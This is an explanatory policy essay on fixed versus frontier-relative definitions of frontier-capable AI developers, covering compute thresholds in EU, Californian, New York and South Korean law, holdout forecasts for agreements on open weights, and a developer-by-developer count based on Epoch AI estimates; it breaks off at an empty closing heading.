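# Absolute and frontier-relative definitions of a frontier-capable AI developer

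## What is a frontier-capable developer, and why count them?

A frontier-capable AI developer is an organisation able to train a model at or near the frontier, which can mean either the largest training run to date or the most capable model to date. These are not always the same model. The number of such developers depends on where the threshold is set. Some definitions set it at a fixed amount of computation, and others at a fixed distance from the leading developer. The number matters most to people who want developers to agree on limits, because an agreement among nearly all of them may achieve little if one of the rest carries on and publishes the result.

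### The size of a training run

These models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, a developer feeds the network very large amounts of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than a hundred experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

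The training compute of a model is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication). Engineers also use "compute" to mean the speed of a processor in operations per second, or the chips themselves.

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1×10^25 FLOP (21 followed by 24 zeros) to train GPT-4. It estimates that the company xAI used 4.6×10^26 FLOP, about 22 times as much, to train Grok-3, which it released in February 2025. Because the numbers are so large, researchers compare them in orders of magnitude. Grok-3's training compute is about 1.3 orders of magnitude greater than GPT-4's. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2.

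About 23 months separate the two releases. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard shows the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of almost exactly 22 in 23 months, so Grok-3's training compute was about what the trend implied for the next leader.

Most of these figures are estimates, and some are rough. Epoch can calculate a model's training compute when the developer discloses its hardware and the length of the run. When the developer discloses nothing useful, Epoch often infers the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. For language models whose compute is known, the inferred figures were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size is too small to cast doubt on which of GPT-4 and Grok-3 used more compute, but it matters near a threshold. Epoch infers 1.6×10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's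 Claude 3 Opus, and if the true figure were lower by a factor of 2.2, it would be below 10^25.

### Model, developer, release

A model is distinct from the developer that trains it and from the developer's decision to release it. A model is a very long list of weights. The developer is the organisation with the chips, data and staff to produce such a list, and it can usually produce more than one. OpenAI alone produced eight of the 33 models that Epoch AI had identified at or above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. The number of models also depends on the counting rule. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) counts two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and R1, as one because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. Counting every product separately would give a longer list from the same developers.

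An organisation without a model on the list may still be able to build one. Epoch's list included Llama 4 Behemoth, at an estimated 5.2×10^25 FLOP, while Meta was still training it. Had Meta kept the project secret, the list would have omitted the model even though Meta's ability was the same. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) warned in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that laboratories may build large models and never announce them. They thought it would be useful to establish which organisations could build such models, but did not attempt it. Most later counts have the same limit because they start from known models and then identify their developers.

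One can instead measure a developer's hardware. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and the largest known data centre has about 1.5 million of them. Hardware is a closer measure of ability, since a company with enough chips could launch a large training run even if it has not yet done so. But chips have other uses, and outsiders cannot see how Google, for example, divides its chips between its own laboratory, its cloud customers and its other AI products. This is partly why Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 ranged from around 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

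Release is a separate step, and it comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale that begins with models nobody outside the company can use. The next models on the scale, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, are available to customers through an app or a programming interface, but their weights stay on the company's servers. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are further along, and anyone can download, run and modify their weights. A fully open-source release would also include the training code and data, but only the weights matter for the question of who can use the model.

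A developer can publish the weights of some models and keep others private. OpenAI, for example, keeps the weights of its leading models private but published those of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. We therefore can't predict from a developer's capability alone whether it will publish weights, and a count of open-weight releases will miss developers that could publish a powerful model tomorrow but have so far chosen not to.

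### Why one holdout matters

Suppose ten developers can each train a model that would give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Nine agree to keep their weights private, but the tenth publishes, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run its model. An agreement to cut carbon emissions would still achieve most of its benefit if nine out of ten developers signed it, but this agreement only delays access until the tenth developer is ready to publish.

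This is because nobody can take back published weights. Hosting sites can remove the file, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else saved. Built-in safeguards are also unreliable, because a user who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest because the risks cross borders and cannot be reversed.

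A holdout is a frontier-capable developer that stays outside an agreement to limit development or open release. A university group that refuses to sign but could not train a frontier model is not a holdout, and neither is a capable company that signs and complies.

The example is more worrying because open-weight models now seem to be only modestly behind closed ones in ability. In early 2024, the largest downloadable model was Falcon-180B, which Rahman and colleagues found had used roughly a fifth of GPT-4's compute. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model of the time on a test of troubleshooting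 and hands-on knowledge relevant to biological risk. The paper also mentions competitive and geopolitical pressures that discourage any single developer from holding back, so one developer's restraint is unlikely to lead others to follow.

A holdout can also damage an agreement without publishing anything. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a treaty between the NATO states and China that caps the compute of any training run, while some states outside it retain a much smaller ability to develop frontier AI. Finke worries that a non-signatory that was well behind could acquire enough chips for a run at the capped size and draw roughly level with the leading signatories, which would then want to leave the treaty before they fell behind. On this account, the cap makes catching up easier because the signatories have agreed not to go beyond it. Finke recommends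 a notice period for withdrawal of only four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

Finke writes about states and has in mind a treaty that would bind them, but holdouts are counted by developer, and one country may have several. Its government's policy can turn all of them into holdouts at once, or none. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a much stricter treaty, therefore directs most of its non-proliferation effort at states outside the agreement, beginning with export controls on AI chips and the equipment to make them.

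*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a useful way to think about how much harm a holdout's release does. Withholding a model delays only the people who have no other route to a similar one, such as theft, independent development, or releases by competitors or foreign laboratories. Let q be the usefulness of the model to some group and λ the yearly rate at which that group finds a substitute. In Commey's model, the chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), so an open release adds q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability at that time.

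His baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, the release has added about 39% of the model's full value for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have hardly any other route, gain nearly all of it. Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them, so the percentages are only illustrative. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it implies that an agreement on open release holds back people with few resources far more than foreign intelligence services. A single holdout also makes the most difference to people with few resources.

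A holdout's release therefore also helps defenders. Commey finds that each of the policies he compares, from tight control to nearly unrestricted release, is best under some conditions. Bengio and colleagues list other benefits of open weights, including cheaper research and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect. Whether an agreement against open release would be wise depends on how dangerous the model is. The case for counting holdouts assumes only that, if such an agreement is worth having, its value depends on how many capable developers stay out of it.

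This is why people are interested in holdout forecasts, which estimate how many holdouts there will be or the chance of at least one. A forecast needs a count of frontier-capable developers and an estimate of how likely each is to hold out. That likelihood is a judgement about politics and business. The count depends on how "frontier-capable" is defined, even though it looks like a matter of fact.

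### A fixed line or a moving one

Kumar and Manning (2025) distinguish two kinds of definition in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. A fixed (or absolute) threshold is a set amount of training compute, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. A frontier-relative threshold, which they call "frontier-connected", is a set distance from the largest training run to date, for example within one order of magnitude of it. Epoch AI uses both kinds. It calls models above 10^23 FLOP "large-scale" and models that were among the five largest when they were released "frontier".

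If two developers both train at 10^25 FLOP today, and one triples its compute every year while the other quadruples it, the slower developer passes 10^26 in the third year and 10^27 in the fifth. It keeps advancing against fixed thresholds, but it falls half an order of magnitude behind the leader after four years and a full order after eight. By then it is about to drop out of a frontier-relative count with a tenfold cutoff, even though it started out tied for the lead. The smaller company isn't always the slower one, however. Epoch reports that Anthropic, which started well behind OpenAI, is increasing its spending on compute fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

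A fixed-capability threshold is set at a level of ability, regardless of the compute needed to reach it. That compute falls each year through algorithmic progress, so a developer with the same chips as last year may cross the threshold because methods have improved. This may be the most important threshold for a holdout forecast, because if models become dangerous at a certain level of ability, they remain dangerous even after the leading developer has built more capable ones.

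The number of developers at the moving frontier depends heavily on how the world's compute is divided. Kumar and Manning use the largest-model share, the fraction of a year's total training compute that goes into that year's largest run. If the share is 50%, at most two developers can train at that scale, while a 5% share allows up to twenty if each trains only one such model. These are upper limits, and the true number may be much lower.

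Forecasters disagree about whether the ability to build powerful models will spread to more developers (diffusion) or a small group will pull away from the rest (concentration). Kumar and Manning think that more developers will train at the largest scales in the coming years, and cite newcomers such as xAI and the French company Mistral. Epoch's 2025 projections include a conservative scenario in which only one or two developers keep up the necessary investment, and an aggressive one with more than fifty models near the frontier in 2030. The evidence so far could support either view. Rahman and colleagues found only a few models at the leading edge at any given time, but they also found that once one developer had trained at a new scale, others followed at an increasing rate.

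## Which definitions are in use, and how are they updated?

Governments, research groups and industry bodies have proposed different definitions of the frontier. Some are based on a model's training compute, some on how the model compares with its rivals, and some on the company's finances. These groups also disagree about who may change a definition once it is set, which has become a political dispute in the European Union.

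### What the definitions measure

A fixed amount of training compute is the easiest definition to write down. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and California's frontier model law sets one of 10^26. The EU also uses 10^23 as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. These thresholds differ by up to a factor of 1,000, so "above the threshold" is unclear unless the threshold is named.

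A definition based on distance from the largest training run needs a cutoff, and choosing one is a judgement. Kumar and Manning use cutoffs of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude. Under these, a model counts if it has at least about a third, a tenth or a thirtieth of the compute of the largest model to date.

Distance from the frontier can also be expressed as a time lag, as Epoch does when it compares open-weight models with closed ones. Converting a compute distance into a lag requires knowing how fast frontier compute grows. At fivefold growth per year, Kumar and Manning's three cutoffs correspond to lags of about 9, 17 and 26 months. If growth slowed to threefold, the lag for the tenfold cutoff would rise from 17 months to 25. A count of developers "within a factor of ten" and a count of developers "within a year and a half" therefore agree at today's growth rate but would differ if the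 rate changed.

A rank definition fixes the size of the group in advance. Epoch AI defines "frontier" as the top five models, and some of its earlier work on compute growth used the ten largest. A top-five list would still hold five models if fifty companies learned to train at the leader's scale next year, and if all but two companies dropped out, weaker models would fill it. The size of the list therefore can't show whether the ability to build frontier models is spreading, though the number of developers sharing the five places and the gap between the first and fifth models give some indirect evidence. Rank definitions are better suited to tracking how large the leading models have become.

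Other definitions compare a model's capabilities with those of existing models. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, they defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Read strictly, this excludes models that only match the most advanced ones. The UK government's definition for its AI Safety Summit the same year covered highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so it includes a developer that has just caught up. Neither definition specifies a test for comparing models, and a model can lead in mathematics while trailing in biology.

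*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (general models that developers can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. This definition sets a fixed capability threshold. A regulator wants to know which developers to watch before training starts, but nobody can test a model for dangerous capabilities before it exists. The paper's appendix on regulatory definitions therefore discusses training compute as a proxy, with 10^26 FLOP as an example.

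Finally, a definition can be based on the developer's revenue or spending. California uses revenue alongside compute, and some authors want to rely much more on the company's size.

### Two definitions in one European law

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model falls into this class mainly by having "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models (quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a law firm's summary). This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, and those of 2026 are well ahead of those of 2023.

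The law also sets a fixed compute threshold as a shortcut. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, a model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This presumption was reasonable when the threshold was close to the compute used for the best models, but the two are now far apart. A new model trained with 1.2×10^25 FLOP has about a fortieth of the compute that Epoch estimates for Grok-3, which is itself no longer new, yet the law presumes that the new model matches the best in the world.

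A developer can try to rebut the presumption through the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*. The provider, which is the company that puts the model on the market under its own name, must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or after it becomes known that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission explains in its FAQ that providers may show that their model does not match or exceed the most advanced ones. Safety measures generally don't help, because a model with a reduced risk still presents a risk. The extra duties apply unless and until the Commission accepts the provider's arguments.

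Developers whose models exceed the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, but Article 52 allows an exception for some whose models are well behind the frontier. This arrangement is sensible as long as few developers need the exception. If most models above the threshold are well behind the frontier, exceptions become the norm, and the Commission has to assess them one model at a time.

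The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest. Without a designation, providers of models below the threshold do not have to notify anyone or meet the extra safety and security duties.

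Designation is easy to confuse with ordinary classification. A model above the compute threshold counts as a systemic-risk model without any decision by the Commission, so a claim that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for these models, has "designated" a well-known model may just mean that somebody estimated its compute to be above the threshold. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrets. The Commission's pages on the two articles and its answers to common questions name no designated model. Lists by outsiders, including Epoch's, are estimates of which models have crossed the threshold and do not record regulatory decisions.

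The definitions also depend on what counts as one model. The Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the long first phase of training) as one model, whatever their marketing names. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model with Grok-3's estimated training compute, that would be about 1.5×10^26 FLOP. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company cannot know or estimate its training compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24, which is 46 times lower. The same modification could therefore make one company a provider and leave another a customer, depending on whether each can know or estimate the original's training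 compute.

Compute used to generate synthetic training data also counts, unless the data are publicly accessible, but compute used to train the model that generated the data does not. Providers may estimate their total from either the model's architecture or the hardware and its running time. They can make this estimate in advance, and the Commission expects them to do so before a large pre-training run begins.

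The Act's list is still not a list of frontier-capable developers, because the duties concern models on the EU market. Using a model internally can count as placing it on the market, for example when the model is essential to a service for European customers, but models used solely for scientific research are outside the Act. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Kumar and Manning point out that neither the EU nor the US would apply its rules to a model trained and offered only in another jurisdiction, such as China. The developer of such a model could easily be a holdout, and the regulator's list would omit it.

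The Act applies to open-weight developers that operate in Europe. It exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they fall into the systemic-risk class. The threshold for that class therefore makes a large practical difference to these developers.

### The dispute over raising the European line

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It can do so through a delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts itself under a power given to it by the legislature. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect without a new law.

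Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that France and Germany wanted the Commission to use this power to raise the threshold and ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

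The Commission had still not committed itself by spring 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, called the 2023 threshold outdated and wrote that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Lack of preparation probably doesn't fully explain the delay. The Commission's research centre had assembled a pool of outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025, and one of the six resulting reports covered training compute thresholds (JRC, 2025).

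The amendments of July 2026 postponed duties for high-risk AI systems and added new prohibitions but left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They only restate the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, which runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The threshold was therefore still 10^25 FLOP when the Commission gained full enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Until then the threshold had mostly meant paperwork for companies, but the Commission can now investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

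Raising the threshold tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, would have excluded nearly every developer when the argument began. According to Kumar and Manning, about thirty publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and only two exceeded 10^26. The ratio between the two counts has certainly fallen since then, as more developers have trained models above 10^26 FLOP.

The legal case for raising the 10^25 FLOP threshold is stronger than the politics may suggest. If "high-impact" means matching the most advanced models, a threshold that many second-rank models exceed is a poor indicator of it. But Article 51 gives algorithmic improvements as one reason for an update, and these can support a change in either direction. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given ability, so a threshold meant to track that ability should fall, while one meant to track the leading developers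 should rise, because they use the better algorithms too and also have more compute. Kumar and Manning note that the EU can move the threshold either way. The phrase "reflect the state of the art" supports raising it, which I think is the more natural reading of the definition as a whole, but the phrase doesn't show that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has become harmless.

### California, New York and South Korea

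The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which the governor signed as SB 53 in September 2025, defines frontier models by an absolute threshold. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes a frontier model under the law as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The Act is concerned with catastrophic risk, for which it also uses an absolute threshold. Such risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

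A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. This definition comes closer to measuring ability than the European rule does, because a company qualifies during its first large training run, before it has anything to sell. But most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A new laboratory with rich investors and no customers could therefore train the world's largest model and still have only the lighter duties. A very large company has no duties under this definition if all its models stay below 10^26.

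The revenue figure was previously $100 million. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the change among those that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The same changes removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state's Department of Technology must instead assess recent developments by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and recommend whether to update the definitions. The legislature must then pass an amendment to make any update. California's threshold is therefore harder to change than Europe's, although neither has changed so far.

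The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used a test based on cost. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, and a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the compute for this cost more than $5 million. Distillation can pass on much of a large model's ability with a small fraction of the compute, so a threshold based on compute alone will miss the smaller model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law and replaced the spending test with a revenue test of $500 million.

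South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies safety duties to systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a threshold set by presidential decree. The threshold is currently 10^26 FLOP, and the government can change it by amending the decree, without amending the Act.

### A line that open models could have moved

The US AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, also had a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Models above it were "controlled models", and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, could adjust the figure. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, so it has no force today.

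The framework is still of interest for its treatment of open models. It did not control published weights, and it appears to have also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. This makes sense, because locking up a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. Such an exemption adds a moving threshold to the fixed one, set by open models rather than by the largest training run. A single powerful open release by a holdout would then have freed every weaker closed model from control at once, including those of companies that had never agreed to openness.

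### Should the line move by itself?

A fixed threshold is practical because a developer can work out before training whether its next model will cross it, and nothing another company does can change the answer. But the threshold becomes outdated as leading developers train ever larger models and algorithmic progress changes what a given amount of compute can achieve. Kumar and Manning also expect the number of models above any fixed threshold to grow faster each year, which would strain the authorities supervising them. They say governments can either hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models, or exempt some models from the rules altogether.

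The European Commission has the power to revise the threshold but has so far put off the decision. Every revision helps some developers and hurts others, and because they know which they are, the authority has to act in the face of their lobbying. A threshold that moved automatically would avoid both the lobbying over each revision and the delay.

Kumar and Manning sketch how a frontier-relative definition might work. At the start of each three-month period, the regulator looks up the size of the largest existing model. Any model a developer trains during that period is subject to additional reporting or transparency requirements if it is at least one-tenth that size.

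Suppose the largest model on 1 January was trained with 5×10^26 FLOP, so the threshold for the first quarter is a tenth of that, 5×10^25. In February a rival trains a model with 2×10^27 FLOP, but the threshold doesn't rise to 2×10^26 until 1 April. A company that completes a run of 10^26 FLOP in March therefore has to report it, but wouldn't have to if the run finished in April. Quarterly updates give developers some certainty, but a company whose training lasts longer than three months would still begin without knowing which threshold will apply at the end.

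Under this rule, a rival's training run can release a company from its legal duties but can't impose new ones. The threshold depends on the largest model to date, which only a larger model can replace, so it never falls unless the regulator corrects a mistake. This weakens the common objection that a moving threshold is unfair because it lets a rival change a company's legal duties.

To me the release is the more serious problem.

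The 10^26 FLOP model in the example is just as capable in April as it was in March. For Kumar and Manning, the choice between an absolute and a relative definition depends on whether a model's risk comes partly from the absolute amount of compute behind it or from its position relative to the frontier. The relative view has some merit, because once better models are widely available, a weaker one adds little to what an attacker can already do, and defenders have had time to prepare. But this assumes that attackers have access to the better models. If the leaders keep their weights private, a model well behind them may still be the best that anyone can download.

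A threshold that moves with the frontier also requires the regulator to know how much compute the largest training run used, which its developer may keep secret. Public estimates are a weak substitute. Epoch AI grades its compute figures by reliability. Figures labeled "confident" should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. The narrowest of Kumar and Manning's bands is hardly wider than the error on a good estimate.

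Errors in compute estimates also affect more developers under a frontier-relative definition than under a fixed threshold. If Epoch misjudges the compute used for one company's model, a count of developers above 10^25 FLOP is wrong by at most one, but a relative cutoff shifts for every developer if that model is the largest. For example, if the largest model used three times the estimated compute, a cutoff set at one-tenth of that model's compute would be a third of what it should be, and it would cover companies that should be exempt. A regulator could demand exact figures from companies under its authority, but not for a secret training run abroad.

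Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies instead of models, with duties that begin when a developer's spending on AI research and development passes a high level, such as a billion dollars a year. They argue this partly because a model's training compute is becoming a worse guide to its abilities, since developers now gain a lot from methods that use extra compute when the model answers a question. They also argue that many of the risks depend on how well a company protects its weights and what it does with models that it uses only internally, which rules for individual models can miss. A spending threshold would also exempt a small company that trains one large model.

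A list of companies is shorter than a list of models and changes less often, which may appeal to regulators with few staff. Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, who wants the European authorities to concentrate on the few providers that develop the most capable models.

The company is also the natural unit for counting holdouts, but spending is a less reliable way to decide which companies belong on the list. A large firm can spend a billion dollars on AI research without training anything near the frontier, while an efficient laboratory can come close to the leaders on much less, particularly if it learns from their published methods or distils their models. Like a compute threshold, a spending threshold would also become outdated as the industry's budgets grow. Listed companies publish audited accounts, but a private or state-backed laboratory in a country outside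 the agreement may publish none.

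## How many developers qualify now under each definition?

The best public basis for a count is Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which in mid-2025 included 33 models from twelve developers. Two developers had passed 10^26 FLOP, and five had trained a model within a factor of ten of the largest run. Later figures are much patchier because the leading companies now disclose very little about how they train their models.

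### How Epoch found the models

Epoch's staff reviewed every recent release from seven developers known to have enough hardware for very large runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. To find less famous developers, they searched public leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to be above 10^25 FLOP, such as the original GPT-4 and Inflection-2. For Chinese models, they used two China-focused leaderboards and looked at anything that beat models known to be slightly under that threshold. They also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, where developers publish model weights.

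A search like this should find nearly all the strong language models. It could miss a developer that used 10^25 FLOP to train a mediocre one, though that developer would matter less to a holdout forecast.

Video generators are harder to assess because they have no standard tests. Epoch compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, whose training compute was slightly under 10^25 FLOP. Users preferred OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen, and both companies had more chips than Meta, so Epoch listed the two models without a compute estimate. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing model at this scale.

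### The count by developer

The table groups Epoch's 33 models by developer. The last column shows how many times more compute Grok-3 used than the developer's largest model with a compute estimate.

| Developer | Models on the list | Largest model with an estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok-3's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2 | Grok-3 | 4.6×10^26 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 5 | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5×10^26 | 3.1 |
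| OpenAI | 8 | GPT-4.5 | 6.4×10^25 | 7.2 |
| Meta | 2 | Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2×10^25 | 8.8 |
| Google | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0×10^25 | 9.2 |
| Zhipu AI | 2 | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6×10^25 | 13 |
| ByteDance | 1 | Doubao-pro | 2.5×10^25 | 18 |
| Mistral AI | 2 | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1×10^25 | 22 |
| Nvidia | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8×10^25 | 26 |
| Aramco | 1 | Metabrain AI | 1.1×10^25 | 42 |
| Huawei | 1 | Pangu Ultra | 1.1×10^25 | 42 |
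| Inflection AI | 2 | Inflection-2 | 1.0×10^25 | 46 |

Only xAI and Anthropic exceed the absolute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI, Meta and Google also exceed the frontier-relative threshold of 4.6×10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Grok-3's compute, which brings that count to five. With Kumar and Manning's narrower cutoff of half an order of magnitude, the frontier-relative count falls to two, xAI and Anthropic. With their wider cutoff of one and a half orders, it rises to nine, and Nvidia is the last included.

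The factor-of-ten rule was therefore stricter than the 10^25 line in mid-2025 and looser than the 10^26 line. A fixed line set near the frontier is stricter than the factor-of-ten rule at first and becomes looser once the largest training run exceeds ten times the line. When GPT-4 was the largest model, a tenth of its compute was 2.1×10^24 FLOP, so the 10^25 line required about five times as much compute as the relative rule. That order reversed in February 2025 with the release of Grok-3, which Epoch AI records as the first model above 10^26 FLOP. The 10^26 line stays stricter than the factor-of-ten rule until somebody trains a model with more than 10^27 FLOP.

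One or two models can greatly change the relative count, even if the other developers' chips and staff stay the same. Without Grok-3, the largest model on the list would be Claude Opus 4, and nine developers would be within a factor of ten of it. Without Claude Opus 4 as well, GPT-4.5 would be the largest, and all twelve would qualify.

### How firm are these numbers?

Eight of the 33 entries have no compute figure, and all eight belong to OpenAI or Google. Some are reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which do extra computation while they answer. Their test scores reflect more than their training, so Epoch does not try to infer training compute from those scores. It includes these models because their developers probably built them on models that were already above the threshold.

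Google's place among the five depends on Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a 2023 model that exceeds the cutoff by 9%, because Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro have no training compute figures. Meta's place depends on Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Meta's largest finished model, Llama 3.1-405B, used 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which is below the cutoff.

The count of two developers above 10^26 is no more certain. Anthropic has published no figure for Claude Opus 4. Epoch estimated 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, reasoning that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the size of GPT-4, that Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of it, and that Opus 4 is larger still. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, Anthropic is below 10^26 but still within a factor of ten of Grok-3. The table puts OpenAI below 10^26 because it gives GPT-4.5 a seventh of Grok-3's compute, but Epoch's note on Claude Opus 4 describes both as "next-generation"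 models of perhaps comparable scale. If the note is closer to the truth, OpenAI was probably above 10^26 too.

Epoch estimated GPT-4.5's training compute from its test scores. For each test, Epoch fits a curve relating scores to training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that corresponds to the new model's score on each test and takes the median. To check the method, Epoch left out some of the known models one at a time and estimated their compute. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9×10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5×10^25, and a Llama-3 model used 6.3×10^24 but was estimated at 2.0×10^25. Both models were below the European threshold, but the estimates put them above it.

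Such errors put only two of the twelve developers in doubt, Aramco and Mistral. Three others (Nvidia, Huawei and Inflection) are also within a factor of 2.2 of the 10^25 FLOP line, but they disclosed enough for a fairly precise figure. The total could also be too low, since Epoch found 22 more models that it believes are under the line but can't confidently rule out. Not all of these would add a developer. They include the video generators Seedance, whose maker ByteDance is already on the list, and Kling, whose maker Kuaishou would be new.

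### Does Inflection still count?

Inflection AI reported 1.0×10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, exactly at the threshold. It reported that the successor, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4×10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch lists Inflection-2.5 at 1.0×10^25 FLOP because it assumes the better model took at least as much compute as Inflection-2. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff.

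Inflection will always appear on a list of models, which is reasonable for a law about models. But a holdout forecast depends on who could train such a model now, and a company that has lost most of its researchers probably couldn't without rebuilding.

Counting only developers with a qualifying model in the past two years would, by late 2026, remove Inflection, but it would also wrongly remove Nvidia and Mistral. Their listed models date from mid-2024, and data on their newer models is missing. Counting only each developer's latest model also works poorly. Epoch AI's comparison of US and Chinese models puts Zhipu's GLM-4.6, from September 2025, at 4.4×10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of its estimate for GLM-4-Plus, from a year earlier. Zhipu may have chosen to train a smaller, more efficient model, or the older estimate, which Epoch inferred from test scores, may be too high. Neither would mean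 that Zhipu has lost the ability to train at the larger scale.

A frontier-relative count partly avoids this problem because a developer that stops scaling drops out as others advance. Inflection was already 46 times below the top in mid-2025.

### The count in late 2026

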